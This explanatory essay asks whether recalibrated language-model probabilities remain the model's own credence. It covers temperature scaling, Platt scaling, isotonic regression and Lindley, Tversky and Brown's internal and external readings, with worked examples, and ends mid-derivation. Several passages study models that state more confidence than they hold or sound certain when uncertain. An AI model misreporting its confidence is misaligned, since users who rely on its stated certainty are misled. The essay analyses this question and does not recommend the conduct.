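# Whether recalibrated language model probabilities still belong to the model

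## What recalibration changes and what is in dispute

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next, and people who use such models to answer questions or make forecasts often treat those probabilities as degrees of confidence. Many of these probabilities are inaccurate. For example, a model may put 95% on answers that are right only about 80% of the time. The usual fix is recalibration. An analyst compares the model's probabilities with how often its answers were right on questions with known answers, then fits a function (the correcting map) that turns each raw probability into one closer to the observed frequency. The recalibrated probability is generally better to bet on, but it is less clear whether it belongs to the model. It may reveal a confidence the model already had, or it may come from a new forecaster, made up of the model and the analyst's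 correction, while the model itself remains as overconfident as before.

### Credence and calibration

A credence is somebody's degree of confidence that a proposition is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is more confident of rain than of heads on a fair coin. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the philosophers Keeling and Street (2024) describe credences as real mental states that, together with what an agent wants, explain what the agent does.

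Calibration is a relation between stated probabilities and the world. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In general, perfect calibration requires that

Pr(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite set of answers can verify this for every p, so analysts sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives the calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. The curve lies on the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and falls below it for an overconfident one. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as a single number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions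 in each bin.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out that a system which guesses at random on two-way questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. Nobody would conclude that it had weighed the evidence on each question and found it evenly balanced. People also plainly hold credences that are far out of line with the facts. So a number's calibration is at best weak evidence about whether it is anyone's credence.

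### How a model arrives at 0.95

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a logit, a real-valued score that is higher the more likely the token is to come next. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Developers typically train with T = 1, and a language model's "raw probability" is the softmax output at that setting. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and flattens the distribution, while one below 1 sharpens it.

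The formula gives probabilities for individual tokens. The probability of an answer that runs over several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out a difficulty with this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model is certain of the claim. Researchers often avoid this problem by fixing the form of the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the possible answers with letters, so that the model could choose one with a single token. They found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions in this format.

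Yes/no questions are the simplest case. Suppose a model answers 200 of them, splits all of its probability between "yes" and "no", and gives 0.95 to its chosen answer every time. It gets 162 right, or 81%, so its calibration curve is a single point well below the diagonal and its ECE is 0.14. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, between the two logits. If the analyst sets the temperature to 2, the gap halves to 1.47 and the softmax returns 0.813, very close to the observed frequency. This changes the reported probability but not the network's weights. All 200 answers also stay the same, because dividing both logits by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

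Real cases look much like this one. Kadavath and colleagues examined assistant models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training that rewards the responses people prefer. The models appeared badly miscalibrated at T = 1, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

### Three things called the model's confidence

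The 0.95 in the example is the probability of the answer's token. Researchers also use "confidence" for two other quantities, and mixing up the three causes much confusion.

Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the option labelled "True". This measure, which they call P(True), is still a token probability, but the token is now part of an evaluation of an answer instead of the answer itself. The remaining method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 897 when asked for 952 minus 55 and then writes "61%" as its confidence. The model generates that figure token by token, like any other text, and it need not equal any probability inside the network.

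Tian and colleagues measured all three on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ), and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Many of the assistants they studied did not expose token probabilities, so for the first two measures they estimated probabilities from how often each response appeared in repeated samples.

| Kind of confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on TruthfulQA |
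|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Percentage stated in words | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |

The stated percentages come out best here. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that a review by Steyvers and Peters found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Part of the disagreement may come from how token probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score (a geometric mean over the answer's tokens) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked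 for a confidence. Changing the prompt also changed the ranking of the answers, so rescaling the scores with a temperature could not reconcile the two sets. "The token probability of the answer" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies the prompt.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two ways a model might arrive at the percentage it states. It could read the figure off its token probabilities, or it could separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. Some evidence favours the second. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems and found that it had not simply learned to put its logits into words. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), more recent work has found internal representations that explain some of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do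 not. The same paper also reports that stated confidence can be of limited use in small models, because assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximal one more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

An analyst can recalibrate any of the three quantities. Tian and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the stated percentages, which lowered the ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. The question of whether a corrected probability still belongs to the model therefore applies to stated percentages as well as token probabilities.

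### Whose number is 0.813?

One answer is that the recalibrated probability is the model's. On this view, the state of the network amounted to a credence of about 0.81 all along, and something between that state and the output exaggerated it. RLHF is a likely cause, since, as Kadavath and colleagues note, reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The raw 0.95 is then like the reading of a thermometer that runs hot. A technician can correct the reading after checking the thermometer against known temperatures, and the checks serve only to establish the size of the error. Likewise, the analyst uses the 162 correct answers to work out how far the output was exaggerated, and dividing by 2 reverses the exaggeration.

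The other answer is that 0.813 belongs to the analyst, or to the system the analyst has built around the model. The model's credence was 0.95, and it was overconfident. Suppose a colleague says she is 95% sure of things and is right about 81% of the time. A listener who knows her record will be about 81% confident in what she says, but he would be wrong to conclude that she was only 81% sure herself. The analyst is in the listener's position, with a record of 200 outcomes that the model did not have when it answered. The recalibrated probability is how confident an observer should be after seeing the model's answer.

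Lindley, Tversky and Brown modelled both readings for human experts, calling the first the internal approach and the second the external approach. The results on the 200 questions don't show which is correct. A model that had a credence of 0.81 but reported 0.95 would produce the same results as a model that had a credence of 0.95 and was wrong too often. Both would have the same calibration curve and need the same temperature to correct it.

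### Insincere or mistaken

Suppose now that the model also tells its user, in words, that it is 95% confident. If its credence was 0.81, the statement misreports that credence, but if its credence was 0.95, the statement was sincere and the model was mistaken. "Insincere" is perhaps too strong a word for the first case, since a faulty link between credence and report could produce it without any intention to deceive. A user who relies on the figure is equally badly served in both cases, but a developer would have to fix the first by changing how the model reports its confidence and the second by changing how confident the model is.

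Published standards of honesty for AI systems depend on this difference. Lin and colleagues count a model as honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent its internal states. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks that Claude's uncertainty rest on evidence and sound reasoning, and that Claude avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". The model in the running example meets only one of these two demands. If its credence is 0.95, it reports faithfully but is badly calibrated, whereas if its credence is 0.81, it is well calibrated but reports unfaithfully.

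A developer could train the model to say "81%" on such questions and change nothing else. This fixes the fault if the model's credence was 0.81. But if its credence was 0.95, the model was sincere, and the training teaches it to understate its confidence, even though the calibration curve will look excellent. Lin and colleagues recognised the general possibility that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, but they thought this unlikely for a model whose calibration held up over diverse questions.

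Other writers worry about the gap between a model's internal uncertainty and its confident prose. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model whose confidence scores match its accuracy perfectly can still mislead users if its answers sound certain, because users see the answers but not the scores. The experiments in *MetaFaith* (2025) suggest that this happens routinely, since models without special instructions gave highly decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. But measuring the gap requires choosing a number to represent the model's uncertainty. In the running example, the statement "95%" matches the raw probability exactly but overstates the recalibrated one by 14 points.

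### Whether there is a credence to find

All of this assumes that language models have credences, which is contested. Keeling and Street conclude that they plausibly do, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They point to experiments in which researchers train a small classifier, known as a probe, on a network's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Such probes do better than chance, so the network carries information about truth. This does not show that the network has beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees.

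They also doubt that anyone can read a credence off the output, and not only because users can set the temperature. Credences attach to propositions rather than tokens, so some rule has to connect them to token probabilities. The simplest rule equates the credence with the probability of "Yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, so the rule must include them. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the rule must compare only affirmative and negative tokens. That leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which express attitudes of their own, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Even a rule that did this would give different results for different wordings of the same question.

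The running example avoids these difficulties by stipulating two tokens and one fixed prompt. Someone who thinks models have no credences can still use 0.813 as a good predictor of right answers without asking whether it belongs to the model. If the model did have some credence in its answer, that credence could be 0.95, 0.813, or a third number that neither the softmax nor the analyst has produced.

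## How the correcting map is fitted and what it preserves

The analyst's only contribution to a recalibrated probability is the correcting map. It is natural to credit the result to the model if the map only rescales the model's confidence, but the case for crediting a new forecaster is stronger if the map contains a lot of information that the model lacked. Analysts mostly use temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which give the map very different amounts of freedom.

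### Three ways to fit a map

The analyst begins with a calibration set of questions that have known answers and were not used to train the model. The analyst records the model's raw probabilities on these questions, then searches for the map that minimises a loss, a penalty for putting probability on wrong answers. The table shows the results for eight invented yes/no questions. The model leans towards "yes", giving it an average probability of 0.62, but "yes" is the right answer to only three of the eight.

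| Raw probability of "yes" | Right answer | Temperature scaling (T = 3.9) | Platt scaling (a = 0.47, b = −1.07) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.20 | no | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | no | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | yes | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1 |

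Temperature scaling takes the logits of all the options, z, and returns softmax(z/T). An analyst who can see only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum:

pₖ^(1/T) / Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/T)

Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and divides it by the sum of the roots. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have square roots of 0.975 and 0.224, which become 0.813 and 0.187 after the division. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains why dividing the logits by T and then applying the softmax gives the same result. Each logit differs from the logarithm of its probability by the same constant, and the softmax cancels any constant shared by all the logits.

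T is the only free parameter. Analysts usually choose it to minimise the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss has a single minimum if the model got at least one calibration question wrong. If the model got them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so a calibration set that is too small can push the corrected probabilities to certainty. On the 200 questions of the running example, the minimum is at T = 2.03, where the corrected probability is exactly 0.81.

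Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, takes the log-odds of "yes" and returns

sigmoid(a · log-odds + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability, and the analyst fits a and b with the same log loss. Setting a to 1/T and b to 0 gives temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a special case. The extra parameter b shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it can correct a lean towards "yes". Temperature scaling cannot do this because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. In the table, the temperature-scaled probabilities still average 0.56, whereas the Platt-scaled ones average 0.375, exactly the share of yes answers.

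Isotonic regression assumes no formula. The analyst looks for the function g that minimises the squared error Σ(g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, on the sole condition that g never decreases. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) traces to a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues, finds this function exactly. On the eight questions it runs as follows:

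1. Sort the questions by raw probability and write down the outcomes: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. Move up the list until a value is lower than the one before it. This happens at 0.60, where a 0 follows a 1. Pool the two questions and give both their average, 1/2.
3. The outcome at 0.80 is 0, which is lower than 1/2, so add it to the pool. The average falls to 1/3.
4. At 0.95 a 0 follows a 1 again. Pool these two at 1/2. Since 1/2 is higher than 1/3, the pool below can stay as it is.
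5. The last outcome is 1, and nothing is left out of order.

Each pool works like a bin whose corrected probability is the frequency of yes answers inside it. The data determine how many levels the function has, up to one per question, so the number of parameters is not fixed in advance.

Because of that freedom, the corrected probability of 1 in the last row rests on a single question. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, use a method that exposes this weakness. For every new question, they fit isotonic regression twice, adding the question to the calibration set once as a no, which gives p₀, and once as a yes, which gives p₁. For a new question with a raw probability of 0.97, the eight questions above would give p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 1, which the formula p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) combines into 0.6. The gap between p₀ and p₁ is wide because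 eight questions are too few to settle the probability. Giovannotti and Gammerman had about 2,500 calibration questions for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and report that their method was consistently better calibrated than temperature scaling.

A more flexible map more closely matches the questions used to fit it. On the eight questions, the average log loss is 0.86 for the raw probabilities, 0.65 after temperature scaling, 0.56 after Platt scaling and 0.41 after isotonic regression. (Answering 50% every time would score 0.69.) But a map should be judged on new questions, and the least flexible map did best in the comparison that made temperature scaling popular, Guo and colleagues' study of image and document classifiers. For one network that sorted images into 100 categories, the ECE was 16.5% before correction, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Matrix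 scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted vector, needs 10,100 parameters for 100 categories, and it raised the ECE to 25.5%. When each category had its own scaling factor, Guo and colleagues found that the fitted factors were nearly equal, and concluded that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

### Cox's slope

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro found one in a 1958 paper by the statistician D. R. Cox. To test a forecaster rather than correct one, Cox fitted a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the log-odds of the forecasts. He then examined its slope, which is the a of Platt scaling or, if there is no intercept, 1/T. If the slope is 1, the forecasts need no rescaling. If it is above 1, the probabilities "do not vary enough", in Cox's words,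 and if it is below 1, they "vary too much". The model in the running example has a slope of about 0.49.

A slope of 1 does not guarantee that a model's predictions are well calibrated. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox called the slope a measure of "spread" and never used the word calibration. They took an equation that predicts the gap between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The new predictions overestimated the gap for every patient, but the slope remained 1.015. Checking the intercept as well would catch this error. However, a model can have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 and still be overconfident at the extremes and underconfident in between, according to *COX calibration analysis*, part of the documentation for the software package calzone.

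Cox's statistic and the analyst's temperature are the same number used for different purposes. As a test result, a slope of 0.49 shows that the model's log-odds are about twice as large as its record justifies. That doesn't mean the model ever held the smaller log-odds that the correction produces.

### The smallest change and the unchanged answer

Two theorems in Mattei and Loureiro's paper seem to support crediting the corrected number to the model. One shows that a temperature disturbs the raw probabilities as little as possible for a given increase in uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where p is the model's distribution over the options for a single question. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Among all distributions q with a given higher entropy, the closest to p is always p at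 some other temperature, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ). For instance, if the model gives three options probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, the closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9 is about 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62, which corresponds to a temperature of 2.7. The theorem requires a single top answer and some probability on every option. Mattei and Loureiro don't claim it as new, and cite a version from 1978.

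This is a good reason to prefer a temperature to an arbitrary adjustment, but it only modestly supports the idea that the result was the model's own. The theorem takes the target entropy as given, and in practice the target comes from the calibration data. Other measures of distance generally give other distributions. For yes/no questions the theorem is nearly trivial, because only two distributions have any given entropy (for example, 0.81 and 0.19, or the same numbers swapped). Any correction that keeps the model's answer, including one from isotonic regression, is therefore equivalent to a temperature on that one question.

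The other theorem concerns maps that multiply the logits by a matrix and add a vector. Temperature scaling is the only such map that never changes the top answer. The proof starts with the case where all the logits are zero. Every option then ties for the top, and the map must preserve this tie, so the added vector must have equal entries. Similar reasoning about other ties shows that the matrix can only multiply every logit by the same positive number and add a common amount to all of them. The softmax cancels the common amount, which leaves a temperature. More flexible maps can also preserve the top answer, but they have to be nonlinear.

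Platt scaling with a non-zero b can change the model's answers. In the table, it turns three of the model's yes answers, those at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, into noes. The number of correct answers rises from four to five out of eight, but the corrected system now disagrees with the model on those three questions. Someone who thinks the model's reports are biased towards "yes" could still hold that Platt scaling recovers its real view, but they would have to say that a model which gave "yes" 90% in fact considered "no" slightly more likely.

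### What stays in order

For yes/no questions, any strictly increasing map keeps all the questions in the same order by their probability of "yes". Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) note in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that someone who acts on every question whose corrected probability exceeds some threshold could select exactly the same questions with a threshold on the raw probabilities. The map therefore also preserves the AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes question has a higher score than a randomly chosen no question. In the table, the AUROC is 11/15 for the raw probabilities and remains 11/15 after temperature or Platt scaling. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence signals it studies may rank answers well even when their numerical levels are wrong.

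On these questions, a temperature preserves the ratios between the model's log-odds as well as their order, so log-odds that are twice as large on one question as on another stay twice as large after the correction. Platt scaling preserves only the relative sizes of the differences between log-odds, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does for temperatures. It can also change which questions the system answers more confidently. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.90 on one question and 0.20 on another, so it was surer of its "yes" on the first than of its "no" on the second. After Platt scaling, the system gives "no" 51% on the first and 85% on the second.

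Isotonic regression preserves less, because it creates ties. The model's probabilities of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 all become 0.33. This can look like an improvement on the calibration questions, because pooling turns pairs that the model had in the wrong order into ties. If a tie counts as half, the AUROC rises to 12.5/15. On new questions, losing these distinctions can make the ranking worse. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that sorting confidences into a few fixed bins lowered the AUROC, although isotonic regression itself did well.

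With more than two options, even a temperature can change the order of the questions. It keeps the options within each question in order, and this is all that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* means when it describes the ranking as preserved. But suppose that the model gives these probabilities to the four options of two questions:

- Question A: 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15
- Question B: 0.52, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01

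The model is more confident in its top answer on A than on B, but at T = 2 the top probability falls to 0.39 on A and only to 0.45 on B. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives the formula. If rⱼ is the ratio of option j's raw probability to the top one, the top probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + Σ rⱼ^(1/T)), summed over the other options. Flattening raises all the small ratios, so the top answer on A loses probability to three other options, while B has only one other option with a substantial probability. A yes/no question has only one ratio, so this kind of reversal cannot happen between yes/no questions.

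How much this matters in practice is unclear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* expects it to affect very few inputs. By contrast, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that researchers can make a confidence score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, and argues that no scale is canonical. Whatever the frequency, the analyst's choice of T helps to determine which multiple-choice questions the corrected system is surest about. (Answers of several tokens are less tidy still, since software usually applies the temperature to each token separately.)

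### Discrimination from the model, levels from the analyst

A division of labour suggests itself for the yes/no case: the model judges which questions deserve more confidence than others, and the analyst only attaches better numbers to those judgements. The mathematics of scoring makes this precise. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports the probability she holds. The log loss is one such rule, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, is another. Let S be the raw probability of "yes", Y the outcome (1 or 0), and C the frequency of yes answers among all questions with the same S. The expected Brier score is then

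E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

The term E[(S − C)²] is the calibration error, and E[C(1 − C)] is the refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, so a correcting map can remove all of the calibration error but none of the refinement error.

On the eight questions, the raw probabilities have a total Brier score of 2.32. Isotonic regression, the best non-decreasing correction, reduces this to 1.17, so miscalibration accounted for about 1.16. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency, 3/8, would score 1.88. The model's discrimination, its ability to tell the questions apart, therefore lowers the score by 0.71. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) applies the same method to weather forecasts,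 fitting and scoring the map on the same data. This is acceptable for a diagnosis but overstates how well the map would forecast new cases.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado further split the refinement error into uncertainty that nobody could remove given the question, and information that the question contained but the score lost. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question, one where the answer is yes 90% of the time and one where it is yes 10% of the time. Always saying 50% is again perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than saying 90% or 10% according to the kind of question. No correcting map can recover the lost information, because the map receives only the score, which is 50% for every question.

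This is the strongest support for the argument that the corrected probabilities still belong to the model. The map never receives the question. Whenever the model gives two questions the same probability, their corrected probabilities are also the same, so any questions with different corrected probabilities already had different raw ones. Some researchers consider the levels unnecessary. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a model's confidence solely by whether higher confidence goes with better answers on average. The reason is practical, since some of the measures it compares run from 0 to 1 while others can exceed 100.

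But a credence carries more information than a place in a ranking, because it determines which bets are worth taking. A bet that wins 1 if the answer is right and loses 10 if it is wrong is worth taking only if the probability of being right exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Someone with a credence of 0.95 should take it and someone with a credence of 0.81 should refuse it, even if both rank all 200 questions identically. Different corrections can also preserve the same ranking. A temperature of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.813 and a temperature of 0.5 would turn it into 0.997, but both keep the yes/no questions in order. If keeping the order were enough to make a number the model's own, the model would have both credences in the same answer. The listener who discounts his overconfident colleague's confidence also keeps her ranking, but the 81% he arrives at is his credence rather than hers.

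### How much one parameter can carry

The defender of the model's ownership can reply that a single temperature contributes too little to make a new forecaster. In the running example, a complete record of which of the 200 answers were right contains about 140 bits of information, and the temperature retains very little of it. The 95% confidence interval for T runs from about 1.6 to 2.7, so the data can distinguish only a handful of plausible values. By a common rule of thumb, half the base-2 logarithm of the number of data points, one fitted parameter holds just under 4 bits, which is too few to identify the 38 wrong answers.

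The temperature in effect encodes the model's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe a variant by Clarté and colleagues that makes this explicit: the analyst chooses T so that the average confidence equals the share of right answers. In the running example, this gives the same T as minimising the log loss, and the only fact about the outcomes that the analyst needs is that 81% of the answers were right. Platt scaling also uses how often the right answer is yes, and isotonic regression can use many more facts about the outcomes. So the reply is strongest for temperature scaling and weakens as the map becomes more flexible.

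Even for a temperature, though, a small amount of information can make a large difference to the forecasts. Knowing the accuracy lowers the expected log loss from 0.61 to 0.49 per question, and the gain recurs on every later question of the same kind. In an extreme case, if somebody gives the wrong answer to every yes/no question, a listener who learns this one bit can reverse each answer and always be right. The correct forecasts would be the listener's, although he supplied only that bit and the other person supplied all the discrimination. Temperature scaling can't reverse answers, because T has to be positive, but the case shows that the amount of information in a correction does not settle whose forecast results.

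It matters more whether the model already had the information. Its activations might represent that it is right about 81% of the time on questions like these. In that case, the analyst used the 200 outcomes to recover information already in the model. Otherwise, the 81% figure came only from the calibration data.

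## Two readings from the study of human experts

In the 1970s, decision analysts faced the same question about people. Many decisions depend on an expert's probability for a war, an election result or a successful operation, and these probabilities are often overconfident or inconsistent with each other. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978; journal version 1979), Lindley, Tversky and Brown worked out what an analyst is doing when correcting them. Their model separates what an expert believes from what the expert says, so it is compatible with both the view that 0.813 was the subject's credence all along and the view that it is somebody else's.

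### Beliefs, statements and the world

The model has two characters, a subject who states probabilities and an investigator who wants to make use of them. It contains three unknowns from the investigator's point of view:

- A, the events in question, such as rain tomorrow
- π, the subject's coherent probabilities for those events
- q, the probabilities the subject states

A meteorologist might give 0.4 for rain tomorrow, 0.8 for rain the day after if it rains tomorrow, and 0.2 for rain on both days. All three numbers belong to q, but they can't all belong to π, because coherence requires the probability of rain on both days to be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

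The investigator has to make three judgements. The first is his own probability for the events, p(A). The second, p(π | A), is his opinion of how good the subject is at judging the world. If the subject is a meteorologist, this means how high his true probability of rain tends to be on days when it rains and on days when it doesn't. The third, p(q | π), is the investigator's opinion of how faithfully the subject puts those true probabilities into numbers. Lindley and colleagues assume that once π is fixed, q doesn't depend on A, so the meteorologist's statement carries information about the weather only through his beliefs.

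The investigator can be another person or the subject checking his own answers. In either case, it matters whether the investigator wants to know π or A.

### Estimating the belief

In the internal approach, the investigator wants to know π, the subject's own coherent opinion. Lindley and colleagues compare this with test theory, in which a pupil's mark is a true score plus some error, and the examiner tries to estimate the true score. The comparison fits the older meaning of "calibration". Cooke (2022) points out in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that scientists and engineers use the word for removing bias from a measuring instrument, and that psychologists began using it for the accuracy of people's probabilities. The internal approach treats the subject's stated probabilities as an instrument's readings of π.

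The approach was designed for incoherent answers. In one example, a subject's probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to 0.83 instead of 1. If all five statements are equally imprecise, the best estimate of π divides the missing 0.17 equally, adding 0.034 to each probability. This correction relies entirely on the laws of probability and needs no record of outcomes.

A single probability can also need correcting. Suppose the investigator thinks that an expert's stated log-odds vary around his true log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the true log-odds average +1 for events that happen and −1 for events that don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An unusually high stated probability is then more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, just as an unusually high exam mark is probably partly due to luck. When this expert says 0.82, the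 investigator estimates that the expert's true probability is 0.80.

In these examples the subject's errors are random. Describing an expert who regularly exaggerates, like a thermometer that runs hot, requires a version of the model in which q is biased. Lindley and colleagues mention this generalisation but do not develop it.

### Learning from the statement

In the external approach the investigator wants to know about A. He treats the expert's statement as data and updates his own probability by Bayes' theorem:

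p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) · p(A)

To do this he has to judge how often the expert would say such a thing if A were true and how often if A were false. The expert's true probability does not appear in the calculation, which treats the expert only as a source of data. Peter Morris had already treated experts' reports this way in a 1974 paper on the use of experts in decision analysis, and Lindley returned to the approach in a 1982 paper.

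The external approach gives 0.92 for the expert who said 0.82. On the investigator's assumptions, the expert is about eleven times as likely to give a probability that high when the event is going to happen as when it isn't, so the investigator should be more confident than the expert sounds. The internal approach lowered the same statement to 0.80. Both corrections are right, because the internal approach estimates what the expert believes, while the external approach works out what a listener should believe.

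Lindley and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, a meteorologist who always says 0.6 on days when it is going to rain and 0.4 on days when it isn't. Anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6. But it would be odd to conclude that the meteorologist was certain too, since he may have a reliable sense of which days are wetter without knowing how reliable it is.

Calibration enters their model on the external side, because an investigator who believes that an expert is calibrated can adopt the expert's probability unchanged. An analyst who fits a correcting map to a record of outcomes is estimating p(A | q), the result of the external approach, and needs a further step to call that result the expert's credence.

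### A misused scale

Before introducing either approach, Lindley and colleagues discuss a meteorologist who gives rain a probability of 2/3 on days when it rains only half the time. They say he is using the probability scale improperly, but they don't consider his forecasts worthless. They say anyone who relies on him should remember that "his 2/3 actually means 1/2".

Taken literally, this is a claim about language. The meteorologist has a credence of 1/2 and expresses it as "2/3", much as a cook might write "a cup" and mean something smaller than the standard measure. Recalibration then translates his "2/3" into 1/2. The 1/2 belongs to the meteorologist, as it would if he had exaggerated, but he hasn't misreported anything, and a listener who takes him to mean 2/3 has misunderstood him.

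It is hard to believe this of a real meteorologist. If he used "2/3" to mean 1/2, he should also say that a fair coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and presumably he doesn't. He would also have nothing to learn from his record, whereas someone who really expected rain on two days out of three would be surprised by it. There is a problem with the other half of his forecasts, too. If he is coherent, he gives dry weather 1/3 on the days when he gives rain 2/3. It stays dry on half of those days, so his "1/3" must mean 1/2 as well. But suppose that on other days he gives rain 1/3, and it rains on a fifth of them. Now "1/3" means 1/2 when he is talking about dry weather and 1/5 when he is talking about rain. (Kadane and Fischhoff later proved a general theorem about this kind of clash between recalibration and coherence.)

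The translation reading is more plausible for a scale with no settled public meaning, such as a 1-to-10 rating of how sure someone feels. A rating of 8 isn't wrong just because only 60% of the answers rated 8 are right.

The remark can also be read more weakly, as advice to the listener. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) suggests that if it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, someone using the forecast might do best to assume a probability of 20%. This reading leaves open what the forecaster thought and requires only the external approach.

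### Why 0.95 becomes 0.813 either way

A hypothetical expert judges many claims, half of which are true. The log-odds of the probability he gives to a claim, x, has a normal distribution with mean +2 for true claims and −2 for false claims, and variance 8 for both. He tends to give higher probabilities to true claims, but his probabilities vary a great deal.

An observer who has no other information about a claim starts with log-odds of 0. In terms of log-odds, Bayes' theorem says that he should add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

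new log-odds = prior log-odds + ln[p(x | true) / p(x | false)]

The two normal densities have the same variance, so their constants cancel and only the exponents remain:

ln[p(x | true) / p(x | false)] = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / (2 · 8) = 8x/16 = x/2

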